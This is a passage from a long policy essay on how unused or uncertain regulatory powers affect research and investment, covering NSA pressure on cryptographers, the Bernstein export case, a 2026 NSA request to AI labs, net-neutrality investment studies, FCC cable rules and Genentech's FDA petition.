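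Hellman had earlier asked NSA staff which subjects to avoid, but they would not tell him. He now consulted Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, who thought that publishing was legal. According to SciLogs' *The Professor vs. the NSA*, Schwartz believed that using the export rules against research would violate the First Amendment, but warned that only a court could settle the matter. Schwartz said Stanford would defend Hellman but could not go to jail for him. Hellman remembers the possible penalty as about five years in prison.

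Two of Hellman's students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, were due to present papers at the conference that October. Schwartz advised against it, partly because a long court case would be harder on a young researcher than on a tenured professor. They wanted to speak anyway, but changed their minds after talking to their families. They stood on the stage while Hellman presented for them, according to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) in Stanford's alumni magazine. The government did nothing. The students and Hellman faced the same law and the same chance of prosecution, but D, the damage that even a successful defence would do to them, was larger for the students.

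The government's own lawyers soon agreed with Schwartz. In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography* that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. In 1981 the office wrote that a revised version was still presumptively unconstitutional for people with no connection to a foreign enterprise. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's summary, it advised the State Department to narrow the rules itself rather than leave that to judges. But in the 1990s the State Department was still telling researchers that they needed licences.

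Formal orders did not last nearly as long. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order for an encryption device he had tried to patent, with the threat of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. Three engineers in Seattle received another for a cheap voice scrambler. Both orders caused a public outcry, and the government lifted them that year. Press attention and protest are easier to sustain when an order names a person than when a vague warning covers a whole field.

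### Voluntary review in the 1980s

Inman tried to get a law restricting cryptographic research, but an internal NSA history describes his bill as "dead on arrival". According to Diffie and Landau (2002), the NSA then hoped that a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal restraints. The committee, which included mathematicians, university administrators and the NSA's top lawyer, rejected compulsory review. It proposed instead that authors could choose to send their papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal.

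The NSA would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could go to a panel of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Nobody had to take part or accept the result. Davida was the only committee member to dissent. He feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one and that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge of real systems.

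By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers. It raised security concerns about two and settled both to everyone's satisfaction. That burden was light, though the count leaves out papers that researchers never wrote and subjects they avoided. The arrangement also had unusual advantages, since the field had only a few dozen people, most of whom knew one another, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through. Inman recalled that the scheme lasted a decade and "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

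The NSA had other leverage through research grants. In 1980 it objected to two proposals that Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest had submitted to the National Science Foundation, and offered to fund the work itself. Adleman protested because he feared his results would be classified. The foundation funded him on condition that he hold back anything potentially classifiable for up to 60 days while officials reviewed it. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to the same wording and negotiated a change.

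Publication turned out to be less dangerous than Inman had feared. Foreign targets adopted strong encryption slowly and often used it badly. He later told Corrigan-Gibbs that, if he faced the decision again, he would ask how quickly researchers could make such systems available to protect American companies. The NSA had clearly understood how publication could harm its own work but overlooked what the rest of society would lose without it.

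### Bernstein's lawsuit

A court finally examined the export rules because a graduate student asked the government what they meant instead of guessing. Daniel Bernstein, at the University of California, Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. The department said he needed one for the program, for instructions in plain English and for his academic paper. After about three years of letters, he sued in 1995. That June the department said the rules didn't cover the paper after all.

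Bernstein won repeatedly in the district court. In December 1996 President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, whose rules had many of the same defects, so Bernstein had to challenge those too. In May 1999 two of three appeals judges ruled for him. The Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) found that officials could refuse a licence on little more than a judgment about national security or foreign policy. If they referred an application to the president, no deadline applied, and no court could review the final decision. The judges quoted an earlier Supreme Court opinion that unlimited discretion over speech intimidates people into censoring themselves, even if officials never abuse it. Bernstein had submitted evidence of this, including a statement from a researcher named Junger, who had censored his own work for fear of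 breaking the rules.

The appeals court agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew its opinion in Bernstein's favor. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the government loosened the rules. Bernstein thought the new version was still unconstitutional and continued his suit. At a hearing in 2002, a government lawyer said that officials did not want researchers emailing them every time they changed an algorithm and would not enforce several provisions. McCullagh (2003) reported that the district judge dismissed the case in 2003 on the basis of such assurances. LWN explained that Bernstein could no longer show that the government might use the rules against him.

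Twenty-six years after Meyer's letter, the courts had still not issued a binding decision in the case. Bernstein did win a good deal, because the rules in 2003 were far looser than those of 1992. But the government kept the remaining provisions in place by promising not to use them, and a later administration could have decided to use them.

### The NSA and the AI labs in 2026

In 2026 the NSA again worried about a blockbuster result, this time from AI. At least three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google, told the NSA and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that their models were progressing unexpectedly fast on mathematics that might help break encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked the labs to pause this work, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. One fear among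 intelligence officials was that China might steal the results.

The New York Times reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The request was several weeks old by then, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). Both accounts rely on unnamed sources. On December 8 the NSA disputed the reports of a pause and said that it was not slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

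The companies published their own account on December 5. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) stated that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that newer standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. They said they had reported the findings promptly, had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, and were restricting access to the results and withholding their methods. Their joint statement does not mention a request to pause or announce a pause. It cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser for the view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

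If the reports are right, the request may not have been a threat in Wu's sense, because nobody has described a warning of what would follow a refusal. Officials may not have needed to give one. Six months earlier the government had restricted two of Anthropic's models overnight, so both labs could form their own estimate of q. But the labs also had good reasons other than fear to cooperate. They had brought the findings to the government themselves, and they too wanted to keep the findings from thieves. An outsider who saw the labs stop work could not tell whether they did so out of fear or for these other reasons.

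Wu's argument fits this case well, because the facts were changing by the week and a public rule would have told adversaries where to look. The secrecy also strengthens Brito's objection, because companies can't learn from decisions they never hear about, and no judge will review those decisions unless a lab complains. VandeHei, who considers the government's handling smart, also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and likens the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime".

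The 1980s review scheme dealt with equally sensitive mathematics, yet its procedures were public, authors could appeal to a panel on which the NSA's appointees were a minority, and officials counted the papers they had questioned. The government could publish similar terms for a pause in AI research, including how long it lasts and who hears objections, without revealing anything about the weaknesses.

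## What legal uncertainty does to investment

A company may delay investing because of a regulatory power even if no official has threatened to use it. If the company must pay for a project now and the law may change next year, it may prefer to wait until it knows whether the law will change. Economists call the benefit of keeping this choice open "option value". Option value can delay a project that would be profitable on average, and the delay depends less on how much regulation costs than on when the company expects to find out.

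### A project worth delaying

Suppose a project costs 100, which the company cannot get back. The project returns 150 if the government leaves the product alone and 60 if the government regulates it. The chance of regulation is 0.3, and the company discounts next year's money by 10%.

If the company invests now, its average return is 0.7 × 150 + 0.3 × 60, or 123, so the project is worth 23. If it waits a year and the government has decided by then, it can invest if the product stays unregulated and drop the project otherwise. Waiting therefore gives it a 0.7 chance of making 50 a year later, which is worth 0.7 × 50 / 1.1, or about 31.8. This is more than 23, so the company waits.

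The company delays only because it expects to learn, by waiting, whether regulation is coming. The average cost of regulation does not explain the delay. Suppose the government instead imposed a guaranteed cost of 27, the average loss from a 0.3 chance of losing 90. Investing now would still be worth 23, while waiting would bring the same 23 a year later, worth 20.9 today, so the company would invest immediately. It would also invest immediately if the chance of regulation stayed at 0.3 but waiting a year would reveal nothing.

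Waiting saves the company from a 0.3 chance of losing 40, which is worth 12 on average. The cost of waiting is a year's delay to the likely profit, about 3.2. If p is the chance of regulation, investing now and waiting are equally good when

50 − 90p = 50(1 − p) / 1.1,

which gives a p of about 0.10. Below that, the company doesn't bother to wait.

The company's choice also depends on when the government will decide. If the decision is four years away, waiting is worth 23.9, slightly more than investing now, so the company waits. If it is five years away, waiting is worth 21.7, so the company invests now. In this example, the longest delay therefore comes from a decision about four years away, and uncertainty that nobody expects to end causes no delay.

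Permanent doubt can still kill a project if regulation is likely enough.

| Chance of regulation | Value of investing now | Value of waiting a year for the answer | Choice if the answer comes in a year | Choice if it never comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45.5 | 43.2 | Invest now | Invest now |
| 30% | 23 | 31.8 | Wait | Invest now |
| 60% | −4 | 18.2 | Wait | Never invest |

An agency that claims a power and then doesn't use it for decades, as the FDA did with laboratory-developed tests, may therefore deter less investment than one that promises a decision in two years. Laboratories kept developing tests, which is consistent with this. But at a 60% chance of regulation, the company would be better off with an answer, even though it would probably be unfavorable, so it doesn't follow that agencies should stay vague.

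The example leaves out resale and competition, which both matter a good deal for AI. If the company could sell its equipment for 90 after a ban, it would lose only 10, and investing now would be worth 32, slightly more than waiting. An AI developer can rent out its chips but can't recover the money it spent training a model it isn't allowed to release. Competition also favors investing early. If there were more than about a 28% chance that a rival would take the whole market during the year, the company would invest immediately. Legal doubt therefore probably delays AI developers less than it would delay a company with no close competitors.

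### The threat to reclassify broadband

American broadband is a good place to look for this effect because the FCC threatened to use a power over internet providers for several years before using it. Title II of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the agency treat telecommunications companies as common carriers, which must serve everyone on fair terms and whose prices it can regulate. In 2010 the FCC's chairman, Julius Genachowski, announced that the agency was considering placing internet providers under Title II. The FCC did so in 2015, reversed itself in 2017, and reclassified the providers again in 2024.

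George Ford, chief economist of the Phoenix Center, a policy research group, has argued against reclassification and tried to measure how the 2010 threat of it affected investment. In 2017 the Phoenix Center reported his estimate that telecoms investment from 2011 to 2015 was 20 to 30 percent below what he would have expected, a loss of $30 billion to $40 billion a year. Actual investment averaged $126 billion a year, according to the Benton Institute's *Net Neutrality, Reclassification and Investment*. Ford found no such fall after the FCC's non-binding internet principles of 2005, which suggests that investors feared price regulation more than net neutrality.

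Ford used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in one group with the change in a group that the policy should not have affected. The version he published in a journal in 2018 used government data from 1980 to 2016 to compare telecoms with five other industries: wholesale trade, transport and warehousing, machinery, computers and electronics, and plastics and rubber. After 2010, telecoms investment was 19.8 percent lower than the other industries' growth implied.

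The FCC relied on this study when it repealed the rules in 2017 under President Trump (Truth on the Market, *An Inconvenient Truth*, 2023). In its 2024 order, under President Biden, the FCC gave the study "no probative value". Politics may have played a part, but the government had also revised the data. Real telecoms investment fell by 6.2 percent from 2004–2009 to 2011–2016 in the old figures, but rose by 10.2 percent in the revised ones.

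The FCC's staff put the revised data into Ford's original model, and most of the effect disappeared. They then dropped transport and warehousing, an industry that had boomed with online shopping after 2010 and made telecoms look weak by comparison. That left a gap of 2.7 percent. If the threat had done nothing, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 71 percent of the time.

Ford (2024) objected in *In Response to the FCC* that new data require a new choice of comparison industries. He argued that his original five no longer fitted because telecoms investment had begun to diverge from theirs before the threat. With five new industries, he again found a large effect. He found one too when he used a method the FCC had recommended, in which a formula builds the comparison from a weighted mix of industries.

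| Estimate | Data | Comparison | Gap in telecoms investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, 2018 | Original government data | Five industries | −19.8% |
| Ford, 2023 | Trade association data for telecoms | Twenty industries | −12.6% |
| FCC, 2024 | Revised government data | Ford's original five | −6.2%, not statistically significant |
| FCC, 2024 | Revised government data | The same without transport and warehousing | −2.7%, not statistically significant |
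| Ford, 2024 | Revised government data | Five new industries | About −17% |
| Ford, 2024 | Revised government data | Weighted mix | About −13% |

The FCC replied that Ford had changed his comparison industries only after the old ones stopped supporting his conclusion. It also argued that researchers should choose industries that resemble telecoms for some economic reason, not just ones whose past investment followed the same path. Ford's mix gave the most weight to transport and warehousing, the industry the FCC had objected to. These are serious criticisms, but Ford is right that a comparison that fails on new data needs replacing, and the FCC did not offer a better one.

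When Ford extended his data to 2022, the gap grew to about 24 percent measured against the five new industries, and he concluded that the harm was getting worse. But the FCC had lifted the rules in 2018. If companies had only been waiting for an answer, they should have revived some delayed projects once they got a favourable one. Ford argues that such reprieves are "always an election away" and don't reassure investors. That is possible, but it makes his theory hard to test, because investment would stay low whether or not the FCC regulated. Something unrelated to regulation may also have held telecoms behind the other industries.

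### The studies that found no effect

The best-known study on the other side is *Testing the economics of the net neutrality debate* (2019) by Christopher Hooton, an economist at George Washington University who was also chief economist of the Internet Association, a trade group that supported the rules. Hooton compared telecoms firms with all other firms in filings from 2009 to 2018 to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. He found no statistically significant effect from either the 2010 or the 2015 rules. The trade group had published his earlier study, *An Empirical Investigation of the Impacts of Net Neutrality*, in 2017, which found no harm.

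Hooton used an unusual measure of investment, an accounting entry called "capital expenditures incurred but not yet paid", reasoning that it recorded new decisions rather than old ones. Ford (2019), in *Statistical Negligence in Title II Impact Analysis*, answered with the example of a homeowner who orders a $2,000 deck, pays $1,500 and owes the rest. The investment is $2,000, but Hooton's measure would count only $500. Hooton's sample also omitted AT&T and Verizon, the industry's two largest investors. Brogan (2019), in *Study Fails to Show Utility Regulation Does Not Affect Broadband Investment*, also called the study's flaws fatal. Brogan wrote for USTelecom, the broadband providers' trade association, which had an interest in the answer, but the accounting objection still seems sound.

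Even if the measure were good, Hooton's results would not show that the rules had no effect. His estimate for 2010 is a fall of $15.6 million per firm per quarter, with a standard error of about $46 million, so the true figure could plausibly be anything from a fall of $106 million to a rise of $75 million. Average quarterly investment for telecoms firms was $61 million, which makes his central estimate a fall of about a quarter, as large as Ford's. Hooton called it small because he compared it with the highest quarterly investment instead of the average.

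The study is also a poor test of an unused power. Hooton dated the 2010 policy from December 21, when the FCC adopted its rules, so his "before" period includes the months after Genachowski's announcement. That period is thin as well. The sample has only 25 observations for 2009, across all industries, and 270 for telecoms firms over the whole decade. (Quartz's *Researcher says the FCC's central argument for repealing net neutrality has no evidence* mistook these for 270 firms.)

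Simpler comparisons of spending are no more help. Hooton quotes USTelecom figures in which broadband providers' spending fell from $78 billion in 2014 to $74.8 billion in 2016, then rose to $76.3 billion in 2017, the year the FCC voted for repeal. Free Press, an advocacy group that supported the rules, found that spending by publicly traded providers rose 5.3 percent in the two years after the 2015 order. AT&T accounted for 93 percent of the decline found in one analysis. Its chief executive told investors in December 2015 that the rules would not change the company's plans to expand its network, though he later said they could be "suppressive" to the industry's investment, according to Quartz.

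The 2014 figure raises doubt about Ford's first estimate. A loss of $30 billion to $40 billion a year would be roughly half of what broadband providers spent. The comparison isn't exact, because his data also covered many other businesses, including broadcasters and film producers. But reclassification should have had very little effect on most of those, which makes such a large loss harder to believe.

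Briglauer and Yoo (2025), in *Efficiency and Effectiveness of Net Neutrality Rules in the Mobile Sector*, counted four empirical studies of investment and reported that all four found harm. Their table omits Hooton. The four studies are also less independent than they appear, because Ford wrote or co-wrote two of them and Briglauer co-wrote another. One of Ford's studies measured telecoms companies' stock returns around a few days in May 2010, not their investment. Briglauer and Yoo disclose that their review began in a project with Vodafone, a telecoms company, but say they wrote the paper independently afterwards.

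Briglauer's study is useful because it does not depend on American data. He and his colleagues compared 32 developed countries and found that net neutrality rules were associated with a 45 percent fall in new fibre connections. The FCC discounted this finding because the countries' rules differed widely and the effect was implausibly large. The researchers acknowledged that the figure was probably inflated because fibre growth looks very fast when countries start with almost none.

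On this evidence, the threat of 2010 may have reduced telecoms investment somewhat, but a fall of 20 percent is not well established. The research also can't separate the effect of the threat from the effect of the rules, which were in force from 2015 to 2018. The FCC pointed out that nobody in the dispute had measured whether the rules encouraged investment by websites and online services, or whether consumers were better off overall. A company that abandons a project because regulation would stop it from overcharging customers has invested less, but the public may not have lost anything.

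A federal appeals court struck down the 2024 rules in January 2025. In *Wireless Internet Serv. Providers Ass'n v. FCC*, it noted that courts had upheld both the 2015 order and its repeal while they still deferred to agencies. That deference let the FCC reverse its position after elections. It ended in 2024, which makes such reversals harder. If Ford is right about why investors held back, telecoms investment should now recover relative to other industries.

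### The first device of its kind

The economist Ariel Stern found clearer evidence of the harm from regulatory uncertainty in the medical device industry. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) compared how long the FDA took to approve the first high-risk device of a new type with how long it took to approve later ones. The first devices took about seven months (34 percent) longer. The novelty of the technology explained little of the difference, but approval times fell when the FDA published objective guidelines.

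The FDA clearly had authority over these devices, but companies didn't know what evidence it would require, and the first applicant faced delay while that was worked out. Later applicants benefited from what the agency had learned. Stern also found that small firms were less likely to go first, perhaps because they were less able to withstand the delay.

Companies also have reason to wait because they can learn from a competitor's application as well as from an agency's announcement. But if every company waits for another to apply first, there is no application to learn from. Published guidelines help because they let the agency answer some questions before anyone applies, without giving up any power. Stern's result probably carries over to a future AI regulator that reviews models before release, although it is based on delays at an agency that was already using its power.

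### The government's own reason to wait

Governments can also gain by waiting. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research organisation sceptical of early regulation, made this case for AI in comments to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. ICLE argued that a regulator who acts early gives up the chance to learn from real products, and that mistaken rules tend to last because they face no competition. It recommended what it calls "strategic forbearance", in which agencies enforce existing laws against fraud, discrimination and unsafe products, and gather evidence before writing rules for AI in particular.

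The arithmetic resembles the company's. Suppose a rule costs society 20 in lost products, and there is a 0.3 chance that a technology is dangerous. If the government regulates now, it pays the 20 whether or not the danger is real. If it waits a year and learns the truth, it needs the rule only in the dangerous case. Its average cost is then

0.3 × (H + 20 / 1.1),

where H is the harm that a dangerous technology does during the year. If H is 10, waiting costs about 8.5 on average and is clearly better. If H is more than about 48, the government should regulate now. ICLE's argument is therefore strong for AI products whose failures are small and visible, such as a poor hiring tool, and weak for any that could do great damage before anyone understood the risk.

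The calculation also assumes that the government can act when the year is over. If it then has to ask Congress for a new law, H includes the harm from the extra years that takes. Having a power ready makes waiting less dangerous for the government, which is a large part of the case for dormant authority, but it also gives companies a reason to wait.

An agency may wait for evidence while companies wait for the agency to decide. ICLE wants agencies to learn from the products that companies release, but a company that expects a decision next year may not release anything until then. The agency would end the year knowing little more than when it started.

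The Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004, ICLE's main precedent, avoids this problem. By ICLE's account, it barred the Federal Aviation Administration from writing certain safety rules for commercial human spaceflight until 2023 unless a serious incident occurred. The agency still licensed launches, investigated accidents and protected the general public. Operators had to give passengers written notice of the risks. A company could invest knowing roughly when rules might come and what might bring them sooner.

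ICLE credits this policy with helping an industry grow that now includes reusable rockets, private space stations and lunar landers. The evidence doesn't fully support that claim. The law concerned flights with people on board, while reusable rockets have mostly carried satellites and cargo, and ICLE doesn't compare the industry with one that faced early rules. Still, the law shows that a legislature can postpone regulation without leaving companies to guess when the postponement will end.

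In broadband, ICLE took a harsher view of a regulator that left some of its powers unused. The FCC's 2024 order applied Title II to internet providers but declined to use parts of it, including the power to set their prices. In a brief with the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which also opposed the order, ICLE (2024) argued that the authority the FCC kept would itself discourage investment, citing a broad rule on providers' conduct and the agency's power over licences.

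These positions are consistent only if forbearance comes with a commitment. Congress had bound the aviation agency by law, whereas the FCC could have changed its mind. ICLE also recommends waivers, pilot programmes and conditional approvals for AI, and agencies can often withdraw those too. A company will invest more readily based on a waiver if it knows how long the waiver lasts and what would end it.

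### Doubt without new rules

Companies face legal uncertainty even when agencies add no new restrictions, because old laws still apply to new products, often in ways that nobody has worked out. American vehicle safety standards assume that a car has a human driver, so in January 2018 General Motors asked for an exemption for a self-driving car. According to ICLE, the regulator took 15 months to seek public comments, and the company withdrew the request in 2020 without a final decision.

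States also legislate when the federal government doesn't. ICLE cites a count of more than 1,100 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025, and an estimate that a patchwork of state privacy laws would cost businesses more than $1 trillion over a decade. That estimate covers the cost of complying with conflicting rules, so it is little help in measuring the option value of waiting to see what the rules will be. But a developer planning a product several years ahead has to guess which bills will pass. ICLE wants Congress to override state laws on how companies design and train models, which would remove much of that doubt.

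In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues more broadly for leaving the law alone. He says early rules can lock in the first designs and push inventors towards fields that are legally easier rather than more promising. He would rely on general laws on contracts, injuries and fraud, which have outlasted many technologies. Companies can expect such laws to survive the next election, which is an advantage over rules that each administration reverses.

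General laws are less predictable when applied to a new product. A court decides what counts as reasonable care only after someone is hurt and sues, so an AI developer may not learn the answer for years. ICLE partly accepts this, since it asks the White House budget office to coordinate guidance on how existing statutes apply to AI. Such guidance would not bind a court, but companies could learn from it which uses of old laws agencies were considering and which they had ruled out.

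## How established firms use a regulator's unused powers against rivals

A company can profit when legal doubt makes a competitor hold back. An established firm that wants the government to restrict a rival could ask Congress for a law, but the bill would have to get through committees, both chambers and the president, and the rival would lobby against it. If an agency already claims a power that covers the rival's product, the firm only has to persuade a few officials to use it.

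Vague standards make it easier for an established firm to use a regulator's unused powers against a rival. A power that no court has interpreted often depends on a phrase like "the public interest" or "risks to consumers", and a competent lawyer can argue that a competitor's product falls under either. Filing a complaint is also cheap. In an invented example, a restriction on a rival would be worth $50 million to a firm. A lobbying campaign that costs $10 million and has a 10% chance of producing a law loses $5 million on average, while a complaint that costs $200,000 and has a 5% chance of moving the agency gains $2.3 million on average. A firm might therefore sensibly file a complaint that it expects to fail. Even a failed complaint may hurt the rival, because its customers and investors hear that a regulator is looking at its product.

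### Broadcasters and cable television

Cable television began around 1950 as "community antenna television". An operator picked up broadcasts with an antenna, amplified them and sent them by wire to households that paid a fee. Operators usually made no programmes and paid broadcasters nothing for the ones they carried. Cable gave local stations more viewers in places with poor reception. But some operators brought in "distant signals" from other cities, which competed with local stations for viewers and so for advertising.

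In 1959 the FCC declined to regulate cable. It reasoned that cable systems were neither common carriers nor broadcasters, the two main kinds of business covered by the Communications Act of 1934, and that the FCC had no general authority over every business connected with communications. It also could not tell how much cable was harming local stations. It asked Congress for a law instead. A Senate committee approved a bill, but the full Senate sent it back to committee. The U.S. Supreme Court recounts this history in *United States v. Southwestern Cable Co.* (1968).

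Cable then grew quickly. There were about 550 known systems in 1959, serving 1.5 to 2 million people. By late 1965 there were 1,847, and local authorities had approved another 758 that were not yet running. In 1959 only 50 systems used microwave relays, which brought in signals from at most 300 miles away. By 1964, 250 systems used them, and some brought in signals from more than 665 miles away.

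The National Association of Broadcasters, the industry's main trade group, lobbied Congress to restrict cable in order to protect local stations and their advertising sales, according to Macmillan's textbook account, *Reining in Cable's Growth—for a While*. The FCC provided much of that protection without a new law, beginning with the microwave companies that relayed signals to cable systems. In 1965 it required cable systems served by microwave to carry local stations, and barred them from showing a programme within 15 days before or after a local station broadcast it.

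In 1966 the FCC extended these duties to all cable systems and added a stricter rule. No system could bring a distant signal into any of the 100 largest television markets unless the FCC found that this would serve the public interest, and in particular the "healthy maintenance" of local television. Systems could keep the service they were already providing on February 15, 1966. The FCC still admitted that it could not measure cable's effect on stations precisely, which had been a reason not to act in 1959.

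The 1966 order also let a station ask for extra protection by letter, which the FCC could grant without a hearing. Thirteen days after the order, Midwest Television, which owned a station in San Diego, asked the FCC to stop local cable systems from carrying Los Angeles stations. It argued that the imports were splitting the San Diego audience and would eventually force local stations to cut their service or close. After reading the cable companies' written replies, the FCC barred them from carrying Los Angeles signals into new areas until it had held hearings. A single complaint had limited competition in the country's 54th largest television market.

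The cable companies sued, and a federal appeals court held that the FCC had no such authority. In 1968 the Supreme Court reversed without dissent. Justice Harlan wrote that Congress could not have foreseen cable in 1934 but had given the FCC broad authority because communications were changing fast. He gave little weight to the FCC's requests for legislation, since he thought agencies should be encouraged to ask Congress for clarity. In *Bunte*, the candy case of 1941, the Court had counted a similar request against the Federal Trade Commission. Harlan limited the FCC's power over cable to what was "reasonably ancillary" to its regulation of broadcasting. The FCC relied on the same idea against Comcast four decades later and lost.

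### Whether the FCC was protecting viewers

The broadcasters' argument was partly about viewers. A station that lost its audience to cable might close, leaving people who lived beyond cable's reach or could not afford it with no local television. A Senate committee had taken this fear seriously in 1959, writing that the public had no particular interest in any one broadcaster's success but did have an interest in not being left with worse service. The FCC was also trying to fill the ultra-high-frequency (UHF) channels. In December 1964 only 90 UHF stations were on the air, and more than 1,100 allocations were still available. The FCC expected cable to hurt new UHF stations and educational stations most.

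The rule fitted this argument only loosely. One economic study that the Court cited found that cable could badly hurt stations in small markets, yet the FCC's ban covered the 100 largest markets. The FCC could answer that it hoped new UHF stations would open in large cities. But in October 1967 the FCC's hearing examiner, after studying San Diego, concluded that permanent restrictions there were unwarranted. The FCC kept the temporary ones while it considered his decision, and in 1968 it voted to maintain what one of its members called the "freeze".

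A separate opinion in the FCC's *In the Matter of Amendment of Part* (1972) explains that under that freeze, which lasted until March 31, 1972, a cable system could not bring a distant signal into a top-100 market without a lengthy hearing, even if no broadcaster objected. Broadcasters no longer had to request this restriction because the FCC had made it a rule.

New rules in 1972 let cable expand in the big cities but still protected broadcasters. The FCC then gradually dismantled its regulations. It deleted most of its standards for local cable franchises in 1977, and in 1980 it lifted the limits on distant signals and ended the "syndicated exclusivity" rules, which had protected local stations' rights to show certain programmes. Broadcasters and programme owners sued to keep both sets of rules. A court suspended the repeal in November 1980, but in 1981 Judge Newman let it go ahead in *Malrite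 of New York v. Federal Communications Commission*. By then cable reached about 22 percent of the country's television households, according to Stern's *The Evolution of Cable Television Regulation*, so the rules had slowed cable in the cities more than they had stopped it nationally.

### Counting the cost

Economists, including Comanor and Mitchell in *The Costs of Planning* (1972), studied the cost of the FCC's approach while it was still in force. Any single estimate of that cost calls for caution. In *The Costs and Benefits of Regulation*, Hahn and Hird reviewed estimates for many industries and found that earlier researchers had probably overstated the cost of economic regulation because they did not separate real losses from transfers, in which one group gains what another loses. Hahn and Hird still found large real losses after correcting for this.

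Suppose, using invented figures, that a ban on distant signals keeps 10,000 households from subscribing to cable at $60 a year. Each household values a year of service at $90, and providing it costs the cable company $40. Viewers lose $30 each and the company loses $20 each, so the ban costs $500,000 a year. Suppose the ban also shifts $200,000 a year in advertising from Los Angeles stations to a San Diego station. This is a transfer between stations, so it doesn't add to the total cost. An economist who counted the Los Angeles stations' loss but ignored the San Diego station's gain would overstate the cost as $700,000.

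Neither number includes the value of local news to people without cable. If the San Diego station would have closed without the ban, that value might exceed the $500,000 a year that the ban cost viewers and the cable company. If the station would only have earned less, the ban imposed that cost to protect one company's profits. The dispute over whether this was capture therefore depends heavily on whether stations would have closed, which the FCC conceded it could not forecast with any certainty.

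### Genentech and the laboratory tests

In December 2008 the biotechnology company Genentech sent the FDA a citizen petition, a formal public request for an agency to act. According to Welch's (2009) summary, Genentech asked the FDA to regulate every diagnostic test used to choose a treatment, including laboratory-developed tests. Genentech argued that laboratories should meet the same standard as companies that sold test kits, with stricter requirements for riskier tests. It also wanted the FDA to punish laboratories that sold tests without enough evidence for their claims, according to The Gray Sheet's *FDA on lab test regulation* (2009).

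Genentech had a good deal of money at stake. Its breast cancer drug Herceptin was for patients whose tumours have too much of a protein called HER2, so its sales depended on tests. A doctor who learns from a test that a drug probably won't work may not prescribe it. The petition criticised tests by name, including a HER2 test from CombiMatrix. It also named tests from Clinical Data, a company working on how to predict which patients would respond to Herceptin and to Rituxan, another Genentech drug. In Ginawatch's *Is Genentech attempting to stifle competition in personalized medicine?* (2008), an anonymous blogger pointed out that Genentech's future parent company, Roche, had been buying makers of diagnostic products. The blogger suspected, without documents to support it, that the petition was meant to protect those purchases by driving small laboratories out of business.

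CombiMatrix replied within weeks. Its chief executive, Amit Kumar, told Pedersen, a trade journalist, that the FDA had confirmed in writing in 2006 that the company could offer its tests as laboratory-developed tests. He cited a study of 100 more breast cancer cases in which the company's test agreed with the standard method 97 percent of the time. He complained that Genentech had neither contacted the company nor looked at its data before naming the test, although he said he agreed with the petition's key points.

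Other opponents criticized Genentech's petition more harshly. The Coalition for 21st Century Medicine, which promotes new kinds of diagnostics, noted that Genentech accepted the need for a formal rule but wanted the FDA to punish laboratories before writing one, because rulemaking is slow. The coalition added that the Federal Trade Commission could already act against false claims. The American Clinical Laboratory Association asked the FDA to reject the petition (BioCentury, *ACLA responds to Genentech petition*, 2009). In *Regulating laboratory-developed tests* (2009), its president, Mertz, warned that tests for rare conditions such as Gaucher's disease could disappear, since too few patients exist for the trials the FDA would want. The Association for Molecular Pathology (2009), whose members run many of these laboratories, saw no evidence of systemic problems with the tests. Sixteen years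 later, the two associations won the lawsuit that ended the FDA's attempt to regulate the tests.

Genentech also had support from outside the drug industry. The Genetics and Public Policy Center, a research group with funding from the Pew Charitable Trusts, defended the petition in a letter published alongside Mertz's. It argued that a company that pays to get a kit approved is like a drug maker whose product others copy illegally. The analogy is strained, because laboratories were not breaking any rule that the FDA enforced. The center made a better case with the example of a doctor who sent samples of his own blood to six laboratories to measure vitamin D. The results ranged from 14 nanograms per millilitre, a deficiency, to 41, which is adequate. Agendia, another test maker, also wrote in support, according to BioCentury's *Agendia, Genentech, Roche regulatory update* (2009).

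A wrong result matters more with HER2 because a patient may miss a drug that would help her, or take an expensive drug with serious side effects for no benefit. A 2015 study, *Immunohistochemical expression of HER2 in breast cancer*, found that both approved kits and laboratories' own tests could perform well or fail, but that regulation made failure less likely. This finding supports Genentech's main point, but not the claim that any particular competitor's test was bad.

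The FDA itself later had trouble making that kind of specific charge. Its 2015 collection of harmful laboratory tests included the HER2 measurement within Oncotype DX, a test that predicts whether breast cancer will return. The Association for Molecular Pathology responded in *Facts FDA Ignored* (2015). According to The Cancer Letter's *AMP Responds to FDA Report On Regulation and Oversight*, the association objected that nobody was supposed to choose a treatment from that measurement alone.

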